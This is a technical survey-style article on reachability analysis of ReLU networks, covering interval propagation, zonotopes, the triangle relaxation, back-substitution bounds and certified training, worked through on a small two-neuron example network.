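# Layerwise reachability analysis of ReLU networks and the convex barrier of single-neuron relaxations

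## The output-range problem for a ReLU network

Reachability analysis of a neural network is the study of which outputs the network can produce when its input ranges over a given set. That set is usually infinite, so running the network on samples can show that an output occurs but cannot rule one out. Reachability methods therefore compute with whole sets. Most of them propagate a set through the network one layer at a time, and because the true set soon becomes too complicated to store, they replace it with a simpler set that contains it. How much precision this loses depends on how a method treats the network's nonlinear part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Methods that treat each ReLU on its own have a limit on their precision, called the single-neuron convex barrier, and much research since 2019 has tried to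 overcome it.

Such bounds are used to certify that an image classifier keeps its answer under small changes to the image, and to prove that a neural-network controller never issues a command outside safe limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks of both kinds, including CIFAR-100 image classifiers, the ACAS Xu networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and a quadrotor controller whose stability the competing tools must prove.

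### Network, input set and output range

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLUs. Write x for the input vector and set h⁽⁰⁾ = x. For the hidden layers i = 1, …, m,

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  h⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(a⁽ⁱ⁾),

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector of biases, and ReLU(t) = max(0, t) acts on each coordinate separately. The output is one more affine map, y = f(x) = W⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾h⁽ᵐ⁾ + b⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, with no ReLU after it. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. The value a neuron receives from the affine map is its pre-activation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, count the affine map and the ReLUs as two separate layers, which matters once one asks which layers a constraint may link.

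The input set X is usually a box, in which every coordinate has its own interval. For an image x₀, the usual choice is the L-infinity ball of radius ε, which is the box of all x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this box has 3,072 dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² corners. Checking every corner is infeasible, and it would not be enough, because a ReLU network can reach its maximum inside the box. For example, the function −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals −|x|, is largest on [−1, 1] at 0.

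*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the reachable set as the set of all f(x) with x in X. The same definition works for any hidden layer. For a single output, or a linear function of several outputs, the output range is the interval from the exact minimum to the exact maximum over X. Both ends are attained because f is continuous and X is closed and bounded. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that every value between them is attained too.

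An output range in one direction also constrains the whole reachable set, because if c·f(x) never exceeds β on X, the set lies in the half-space c·y ≤ β. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) use this to enclose the reachable set by fixing a list of directions, computing an upper bound in each, and intersecting the half-spaces.

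### Robustness as a bound on two logits

A classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, the logits, and picks the class with the largest one. Suppose it assigns class s to the image x₀. It is robust on X if y_s − y_t stays positive for every x in X and every other class t. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, state this as a minimisation and then turn it into an output-range problem. Both logits are affine in the last hidden layer, so their difference is affine as well:

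y_s − y_t = (w_s − w_t)·h⁽ᵐ⁾ + (b_s − b_t),

where w_s and w_t are the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix. The subtraction disappears into the final affine map, and what remains is a network with one output whose minimum is in question. Ten classes take nine such problems. A lower bound on the minimum is enough for a certificate. If a method proves that the difference is at least 0.3, the classifier is robust on X, whatever the true minimum is. If the method returns −0.1, nothing follows either way.

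The difference between two logits should be bounded as one quantity, because their separate ranges can overlap even when one logit is always larger. For example, if y₁ = x and y₂ = x − 1 with x in [0, 3], the ranges [0, 3] and [−1, 2] overlap heavily, yet y₁ exceeds y₂ by 1 at every input. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that uses separate ranges to form the box of all combinations of logit values. The test counts a label as possible exactly when the box contains a point where that label's logit is largest. If the box contains no such point, no input in X gets the label, so the test is right to rule it out. But the test can also count a label as possible when no input gets it. In the example, the box contains the point (0, 2), where the second label wins, but no input produces that point.

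### The example network

One small network serves to compare the methods. It comes from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, and has two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and two ReLUs:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂,  a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(a₁),  h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

The original has a second output, left out here, and a further ReLU on y, which changes nothing because h₁ + 2h₂ is never negative. Singh and colleagues set out to prove y ≤ 4. (The caption of their drawing has 2 in place of 4, a misprint.)

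Computing the exact range of y takes four cases. The lines a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the input square, and they cut it into four triangles that meet at the origin. Neither pre-activation changes sign inside a triangle, so y is affine there and takes its extreme values at the triangle's corners.

| Signs | Corners of the triangle | y on the triangle | y at those corners |
|---|---|---|---|
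| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 3x₁ − x₂ | 0, 2, 4 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 0, 2, 0 |
| a₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0, 4, 0 |
| a₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The output range is therefore [0, 4]. The maximum occurs at (1, −1), where a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2. The property y ≤ 4 holds, but a method that overestimates the maximum by any amount fails to prove it.

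Both ReLUs in this network are unstable, meaning that their pre-activations can be either negative or positive on the input set; a₁ and a₂ each range over [−2, 2]. Unstable ReLUs cause all the difficulty of the output-range problem. Stability depends on the input set as well as the weights. On the smaller box with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], neither pre-activation can be negative, so both ReLUs act as the identity. The output y then equals 3x₁ − x₂ throughout the box, and evaluating it at the corners gives its range, [1, 3.5].

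### Why the reachable set comes in pieces

The four triangles are an instance of a general fact, which *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states as a theorem. Suppose each ReLU in a network is fixed as either active (its output equals its pre-activation) or inactive (its output is zero). Each ReLU then becomes a linear equation together with a sign condition on its pre-activation. The inputs that follow this activation pattern form a region defined by linear inequalities, and the network is a single affine map on that region. Regions with different patterns meet only where some pre-activation is zero.

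A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and an affine map sends a polytope to a polytope. So when X is a box, the reachable set is a finite union of polytopes, at most one for each activation pattern.

The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because a layer of n neurons can split each incoming polytope into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, and the next layer can split each of those again. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, computed the union for a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. The worst case for these 49 ReLUs is 2⁴⁹ pieces, more than 500 trillion, but most patterns were empty. The count rose from 20 polytopes after the first layer to 1,250 at the output, and the computation took about twenty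 minutes on a personal computer. That is tolerable for 49 neurons, but image classifiers have many thousands, and deciding even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete.

The union is also generally not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For example, the graph of one ReLU over [−1, 1] is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its convex hull is the filled triangle with those three corners, which is the basis of the triangle relaxation.

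In the example network the pairs (h₁, h₂) happen to fill a convex set, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Mao and colleagues give a network on the same input square for which this fails:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). No input produces their midpoint, (1, 1), because wherever both ReLUs are active, the sum u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The reachable set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend from it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its convex hull is the triangle that the example network fills, which has four times the area of the reachable set.

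### Enclosing sets, soundness and completeness

Since the exact union grows too fast, most methods compute one simpler set that encloses it. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) presents both an exact and an approximate algorithm for image networks. The exact algorithm splits the current set in two wherever a ReLU is unstable. The approximate one replaces the split with a single step that over-approximates both halves, which keeps the number of sets from exploding. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) combines the two approaches by ranking the unstable ReLUs by their expected effect on precision, treating the highest-ranked ones exactly, and relaxing the rest to their convex hulls.

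Suppose a set S contains every value that layer i can take, and a method computes from S a set that contains the image of S under the next layer. Then the new set contains every value that layer i + 1 can take, and repeating the argument for each layer shows that the final set contains every possible output. The method also propagates any point of S that no input reaches, such as (1, 1) in the network of Mao and colleagues, and later layers may enlarge the resulting error.

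Given an enclosing set, one can often bound y by solving a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function of real variables subject to linear inequalities. For the example network, one can maximise h₁ + 2h₂ subject to h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The maximum is 4, at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. This bound is exact because the three inequalities describe the hidden layer's reachable set exactly. A convex hull of the reachable set would also give an exact bound, since a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its hull. The hull loses precision only when more ReLUs follow. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently, so the hard part is finding good inequalities.

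A method is sound if its computed bounds always contain the true output range. For the example network, [0, 10] is a sound answer and [0, 3] is not. A method is complete if it returns the exact range for every network in its scope, given enough time. The four-case calculation above is complete for ReLU networks but infeasible for large ones. Liu and colleagues define both properties for methods that return verdicts. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it does, and a complete one never answers "unknown" or reports a false violation. Sound bounds prove the property if they lie inside the permitted region, but if they are loose and extend outside it, the property may or may not hold.

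Soundness normally refers to exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that the rounded output may differ from that of the real-number function that many verification algorithms assume. The discrepancy matters mostly for inputs extremely close to the boundary of a property. In their competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150, which suggests that the field considers a wrong verdict much worse than an inconclusive one.

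## Interval propagation through the layers

The simplest enclosing set is a box, which stores one interval for each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) propagates a box through the network one layer at a time. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so IBP scales to any network that can be run, but its bounds are often loose.

### The rule for one layer

Describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the inputs of an affine map have centres c and radii r (both vectors), the outputs have

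centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values appear because a neuron reaches its maximum at one particular corner of the box, where inputs with positive weights sit at their upper ends and inputs with negative weights at their lower ends. The ReLU never decreases, so for it one only has to transform the two ends: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

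In the example network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Every entry of the first weight matrix is 1 or −1, so a₁ and a₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2. The ReLUs turn [−2, 2] into [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The output y = h₁ + 2h₂ then has centre 3 and radius 3, so its computed range is [0, 6]. The true range is [0, 4], so interval propagation cannot prove y ≤ 4.

All four intervals inside the network are exact, since a₁ and a₂ range over [−2, 2] and h₁ and h₂ over [0, 2]. The error enters when the last layer combines them. For y to reach 6, both h₁ and h₂ would have to equal 2. But h₁ = 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h₂ = 2 only at (1, −1), so x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The box for (h₁, h₂) doesn't capture that the two neurons share their inputs. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a simple example of this in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*.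 For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

### How the error grows with depth

The effect is easiest to measure in a network without ReLUs, whose layers multiply out to a single matrix. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares two boxes for such a network. The smallest box that contains all outputs has radius |W⁽ᴸ⁾⋯W⁽¹⁾|ε, where ε is the input radius. Layer-by-layer propagation gives a box of radius |W⁽ᴸ⁾|⋯|W⁽¹⁾|ε, which can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents contributions of opposite sign from cancelling.

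Without its ReLUs, the example network computes a₁ + 2a₂ = 3x₁ − x₂. The input x₂ reaches the output along two paths, with weights 1 and −2, which add up to −1. Interval propagation adds their absolute values, 1 + 2 = 3, so it gives an output radius of 6 instead of 4.

Interval propagation repeats this error at each further layer, starting from a box that is already too large. Suppose a network applies the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) at every layer. Applying the map twice doubles each coordinate, so the true radius doubles every two layers, while the interval radius doubles at every layer. After ten layers, the true radius has grown by a factor of 32 and the interval radius by a factor of 1,024.

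Mao, Müller and colleagues call the ratio of the two radii the tightness of the bounds. They prove that the tightness of a randomly initialised linear network falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In a two-layer linear network, tightness equals 1 exactly when no two paths between the same input and output have weight products of opposite sign. The same analysis applies to a ReLU network on any input box where all ReLUs are stable, because the network is affine there. Unstable ReLUs complicate the calculation without restoring the lost dependence.

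### Subdividing the input box

Interval bounds are more accurate on smaller boxes, so one can cut the input box into cells, propagate each cell separately, and take the union of the results. If one cuts the example network's input square into n × n equal cells, the worst cell is at the corner (1, −1), where x₂ lies between −1 and −1 + 2/n. There a₁ can be as large as 2/n and a₂ as large as 2, so the upper bound on y is 4 + 2/n. This bound is 6 with one cell, 5 with four cells, and 4.1 with 400 cells.

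No finite division into boxes proves y ≤ 4, because the cell at that corner always has some width. Subdivision can only prove properties that hold with some margin, and a smaller margin requires smaller cells. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because dividing each input's interval into n pieces makes nᵈ cells in d dimensions. For a 32-by-32 colour image, halving every interval makes 2³⁰⁷² cells. Splitting only the cells whose bounds are too loose saves much of this work, and branch-and-bound methods build on that idea.

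Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, combine subdivision with simulation in a method usually called MaxSens. It covers the input set with cells of radius δ and runs the network on the centre of each. It then computes how far the output can move from the simulated value within the cell, which they call the maximum sensitivity. For each layer, the method finds the smallest and largest pre-activation of every neuron, applies the activation function, and records the neuron's largest deviation from its value at the centre. The largest deviation in the layer becomes the single radius used for the next layer. Each cell yields a box around its simulated output, and the union of these boxes contains the reachable set. The method works for any activation function that never decreases.

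The method uses one symmetric radius for a whole layer, which makes it coarser than plain intervals, but smaller cells compensate for this. On the example network with a single cell, it returns [−6, 6] because it lets h₁ and h₂ range over [−2, 2], including negative values that no ReLU can produce.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robotic arm from its two joint angles. They had trained the network on angles between 75° and 105°, and wanted to prove that its predictions stay inside a safe rectangle for all angles between 60° and 120°. With δ = 0.05 radians, which takes about 120 cells, the estimated set extended beyond the rectangle, so the method returned "uncertain". Five thousand random simulations found no violation, but they could not prove that none existed. With δ = 0.02, which takes about 730 cells, the estimated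 set fitted inside the rectangle and the proof succeeded. The finer grid takes little computation with two inputs, but with ten it would need 27¹⁰ cells, about 200 trillion.

### Zonotopes

Another remedy is to track the dependence. A zonotope describes every coordinate as a linear expression in shared variables ε₁, …, εₚ, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. In matrix form, it is the set of all points c + Gε. The analysis of x − x now gives 0, because both terms contain the same variable and cancel. An affine layer turns (G, c) into (WG, Wc + b). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) states that this step is exact. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) traces the use of zonotopes on neural networks to AI², an analyser that Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018.

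A stable ReLU is easy, since it either leaves the expression alone or sets it to zero. For an unstable one with pre-activation a in [l, u], the usual step encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a slanted band:

h = λa + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new variable ε_new stands for the unknown position within the band. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) points out that each unstable ReLU adds one such variable, so the description grows only linearly with the size of the network.

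In the example network, a₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and a₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. Both range over [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 1/2, and

h₁ = ½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃,  h₂ = ½(ε₁ − ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₄.

Adding h₁ and 2h₂ gives y = 1.5 + 1.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ + ε₄, which ranges over [−2, 5]. The upper bound improves from 6 to 5 because the two ε₂ terms partly cancel. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0 because the band dips below zero. A horizontal band (λ = 0, μ = 1) is also sound and gives the interval result, [0, 6]. Neither range contains the other. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that this is typical, since intervals allow only one best ReLU step, while richer shapes allow several that cannot be ranked. Intersecting the two ranges gives [0, 5], which is still too wide to prove the property.

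### What intervals can and cannot prove

The interval error depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives [−1, 2] for the first network and exactly [0, 1] for the second, whose outer ReLU removes the impossible negative values. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) sum nested steps of this kind to show that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable on an interval has a network with exact interval bounds.

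For general continuous functions, Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove an almost equally strong result. Let f be continuous on a closed and bounded domain, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the domain, interval propagation returns an interval that contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], where [l, u] is the range of f on the box. For boxes that consist of a single point, this is the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function. Their theorem is new in that the same network also has nearly exact interval bounds on every box.

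Their proof divides the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a sub-network for each slice. Clipping keeps the interval output of each sub-network within the height of its slice. For a given box, the sub-networks for slices well below the minimum of f output the full slice height, and those for slices well above the maximum output zero. Only four slices, near the two ends of the range, can add error. The sub-networks consist of small bumps on a grid over the input domain, and the size of this grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem guarantees that a network with tight interval bounds exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the same question for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic, using intervals that remain sound under rounding.

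The error δ cannot in general be zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value v at two different inputs on a line, some interval strictly between those inputs has an interval bound that contains v. This rules out an exact network for |x|. The function equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has a bound that contains 1, although |x| stays below 1 on all of [a, b]. (The triangle relaxation can handle |x| exactly, but it has limits of its own.)

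The same theorem gives an impossibility result for classifying three points at −2, 0 and 2, where the output must be negative around the outer two and positive around the middle one. No feed-forward ReLU network can be proved by interval analysis to have the right sign on every ball of radius less than 1 around each point. If one could, its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1 by continuity, so the interval bound for some smaller interval around or beside 0 would also contain 0.

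This is consistent with the approximation theorem, because a suitable network exists for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99. No single network works for all these radii, because the margin shrinks to zero as the balls approach each other. The three-point result is therefore a weak obstacle for real classifiers, which need a proof at one fixed radius. A second result is more restrictive but concerns only networks with one hidden layer. If points are spaced 2 apart along a line with alternating labels, no such network allows interval proofs at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At radius 1/2, nine points are too many, even though a one-hidden-layer network that is robust on them exists.

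### Training networks for interval bounds

Interval bounds are much tighter for some networks than for others, and a network can be trained to make them tight. IBP training computes interval lower bounds on the differences between the correct logit and the others, then puts these bounds into the usual loss function to get an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the input box. Gradient descent lowers this upper bound, which favours weights whose paths do not cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that interval training makes the bounds almost exact, whereas methods that train without intervals barely tighten them.

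Training a network to have tight interval bounds reduces its accuracy. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, exact intervals generally leave only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall matrix free to choose. Training with tighter relaxations than intervals consistently gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

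The best recent methods combine the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Melis and colleagues do this with a teacher network that they first train on adversarial examples alone. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value free to change by up to 2/255, a standard suite of attacks failed against the teacher on 72.41% of the test images, but a complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a student network to imitate the teacher while also lowering the interval loss. The attacks failed against the student on fewer images, 68.39%, but the verifier certified 65.08%.

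Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned several older methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The table compares some of their results with those of the student networks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class throughout the box.

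| Images and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals and teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals and adversarial examples (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals and teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals, plain IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 50.98% | 35.35% |
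| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals and teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals and adversarial examples (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.75% | 30.67% |

At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, well-tuned plain IBP comes within half a percentage point of the newest method, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at that radius has stalled. They also warn that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set, as they did themselves for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy worsened, and they conclude that the published figures are substantially inflated.

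Both groups trained with intervals but obtained these certificates with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. The stronger verifier makes a large difference for networks trained with a mixed loss, which trades some tightness for accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained one such published network for the 2/255 radius, linear bounds without branching certified about 50% of the images, whereas the original publication reported 63% with complete verification.

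## The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

Intervals and zonotopes enclose the graph of an unstable ReLU in shapes with a lot of empty space. The tightest convex shape that contains the graph is a triangle, and many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, build their bounds from its edges.

Suppose a pre-activation a lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and let h = ReLU(a). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the graph with three inequalities:

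h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because ReLU(a) is the larger of 0 and a. The third bounds ReLU(a) above by the line through the end points of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards at zero, so it never rises above this line. Together the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle. The triangle is therefore the graph's convex hull, and no convex relaxation of this one ReLU over [l, u] can be tighter.

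The triangle has area u|l|/2, half that of the zonotope band. Its largest error occurs at a = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to u|l|/(u − l). In the example network, both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both neurons have the upper bound h ≤ a/2 + 1 and a largest error of 1.

### A linear program for the whole network

ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network, so replacing them with triangles turns the output-range problem into a linear program. Its variables are the inputs, the pre-activations and the ReLU outputs. Its constraints are the input box, the affine equation of each layer, and the three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. A stable ReLU needs only one equation, h = a or h = 0. Every run of the network on an input in the box satisfies these constraints, so the program's maximum is a sound upper bound on the output and its minimum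 is a sound lower bound.

For the example network, the program maximises h₁ + 2h₂ and returns 5. It reaches this value at the input (1, −1), where a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2. The second ReLU's output is correct there, h₂ = 2, but the first ReLU's triangle allows h₁ = 1 when the true output is 0. The minimum is 0, so the computed range is [0, 5], the same as the intersection of the interval and zonotope ranges. In general, the program is at least as tight as interval or zonotope analysis when all three use the same pre-activation bounds, because the triangle lies inside both the box and the band.

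### Bounds for every pre-activation

The third inequality contains l and u, so writing down the linear program requires bounds on every unstable neuron's pre-activation. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly. For a neuron in a later layer, one can treat the pre-activation as the output of a shorter network, then minimise and maximise it subject to the linear constraints for the earlier layers. This takes two linear programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons. The programs within a layer are independent, so the researchers ran theirs in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

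Errors in early layers spread in two ways. First, loose bounds make the triangles larger. If we knew only that a₁ and a₂ lie in [−3, 3], the upper lines would be h ≤ a/2 + 1.5, and the program would return 6.5 instead of 5. Second, loose bounds can make a stable ReLU look unstable. Suppose the example network continued with the neuron ReLU(y − 4.5). Its true pre-activation never exceeds −0.5, so it always outputs 0. But the program allows y = 5, so the neuron is relaxed to a triangle that allows an output of 0.5, which the next layer takes as a possible input. Salman and colleagues expect this accumulation of errors to cause the most trouble in very deep and recurrent networks.

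Ehlers starts with interval bounds for the whole network, then re-solves the linear program for each node to tighten them. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so one can repeat the process. He also adds the condition that a counterexample would have to meet. To prove y ≤ 4, one can add the constraint y ≥ 4 and recompute the bounds. In the example network, this narrows a₁ from [−2, 2] to [−2/3, 2] and a₂ to [0, 2], so the second ReLU becomes stable. The linear program then returns 4.5, and another round gives 4.125. Further rounds approach 4 without reaching it. The triangles shrink here because the added constraint discards inputs that cannot violate the property, much as in branch-and-bound.

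### Substituting backwards to the input

Solving two linear programs per neuron is too slow for large networks. A cheaper family of methods keeps one upper and one lower line for each ReLU and needs no solver. To bound the output from above, one writes it in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, replaces the pre-activations with their affine formulas, and continues backwards until only the inputs remain. For the example network:

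y = h₁ + 2h₂

 ≤ (½a₁ + 1) + 2(½a₂ + 1) = 3 + ½a₁ + a₂

 = 3 + ½(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)

 = 3 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 5.

The last step takes the worst corner of the input box, (1, −1). The result equals that of the linear program.

Substituting all the way to the input gives a tighter bound because the contributions of x₂ partly cancel when the expression is written in terms of x₁ and x₂. Stopping at 3 + ½a₁ + a₂ and inserting the largest value of each pre-activation would give 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, the same bound as with intervals. Salman and colleagues point out that restarting from concrete bounds at every layer turns the method into interval propagation.

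The coefficients above are all positive, so only upper lines appear. In general, an upper bound uses the upper line for each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each ReLU with a negative one. A lower bound does the reverse. Multiplying by a weight matrix can change the signs, so with several layers one has to check them again at each layer. For an upper bound, the result is a linear function of the inputs that lies above the output, and the interval rule for an affine map gives its exact maximum over the box.

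This procedure, usually called back-substitution, also supplies the pre-activation bounds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the total running time for m layers of n neurons as proportional to m²n³. The m² arises because every layer needs its own pass back to the input. An early version, Fast-Lin, comes from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which reports that it runs at least a hundred times faster than methods based on linear programming and gives bounds of similar quality.

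Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, the substitution gives the same bound as exactly solving a linear program with the same two lines per ReLU. When the pre-activation bounds are equal, any gap to the triangle program therefore comes from the missing third line.

### Choosing the lower line

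The triangle has one upper edge but two lower ones, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. A method that keeps a single lower line has to replace both with h ≥ αa, which is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). This produces the zonotope band from the previous section, and Salman and colleagues confirm that Fast-Lin returns the same numbers as DeepZ, a zonotope analyser. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, drops this restriction and chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, with α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), has the same precision as CROWN and also accounts for floating-point rounding.

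CROWN's rule minimises the area between the lower line and the graph, which is

½(αl² + (1 − α)u²).

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one of the two ends of α's range. To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues computed the largest input radius within which the bounds prove that the network cannot reclassify an image as a randomly chosen wrong class. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average L-infinity radius over 100 images rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26%. The gain was 21% on a four-layer network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, at about 17 seconds per image on the larger network.

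Minimising the area at each neuron does not always give the best output bound. In the example network u = |l|, so every slope has the same area, but the lower bounds on y differ widely. Using slopes α₁ and α₂ gives

y ≥ α₁a₁ + 2α₂a₂ = (α₁ + 2α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − 2α₂)x₂,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the input box is −2·max(α₁, 2α₂). Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives y ≥ −2. CROWN's rule breaks the tie in favour of 1 and gives y ≥ −4. A slope of 0 for both ReLUs gives the exact minimum, 0.

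Lower lines can also affect upper bounds when a ReLU has a negative coefficient. For example, the true maximum of h₁ − h₂ in the same network is 2. The upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ give a bound of 2 if the lower line has any slope up to ½, but 3 if its slope is 1. The best slope therefore depends on the quantity being bounded as well as on the neuron's own interval.

### The same calculation as a dual problem

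Wong and Kolter derived these bounds from linear programming duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose variables are weights on the constraints of the first. If the first is a minimisation, any feasible choice of weights gives a lower bound on the minimum, and the best choice gives the minimum itself. So one can get a sound bound without solving either program.

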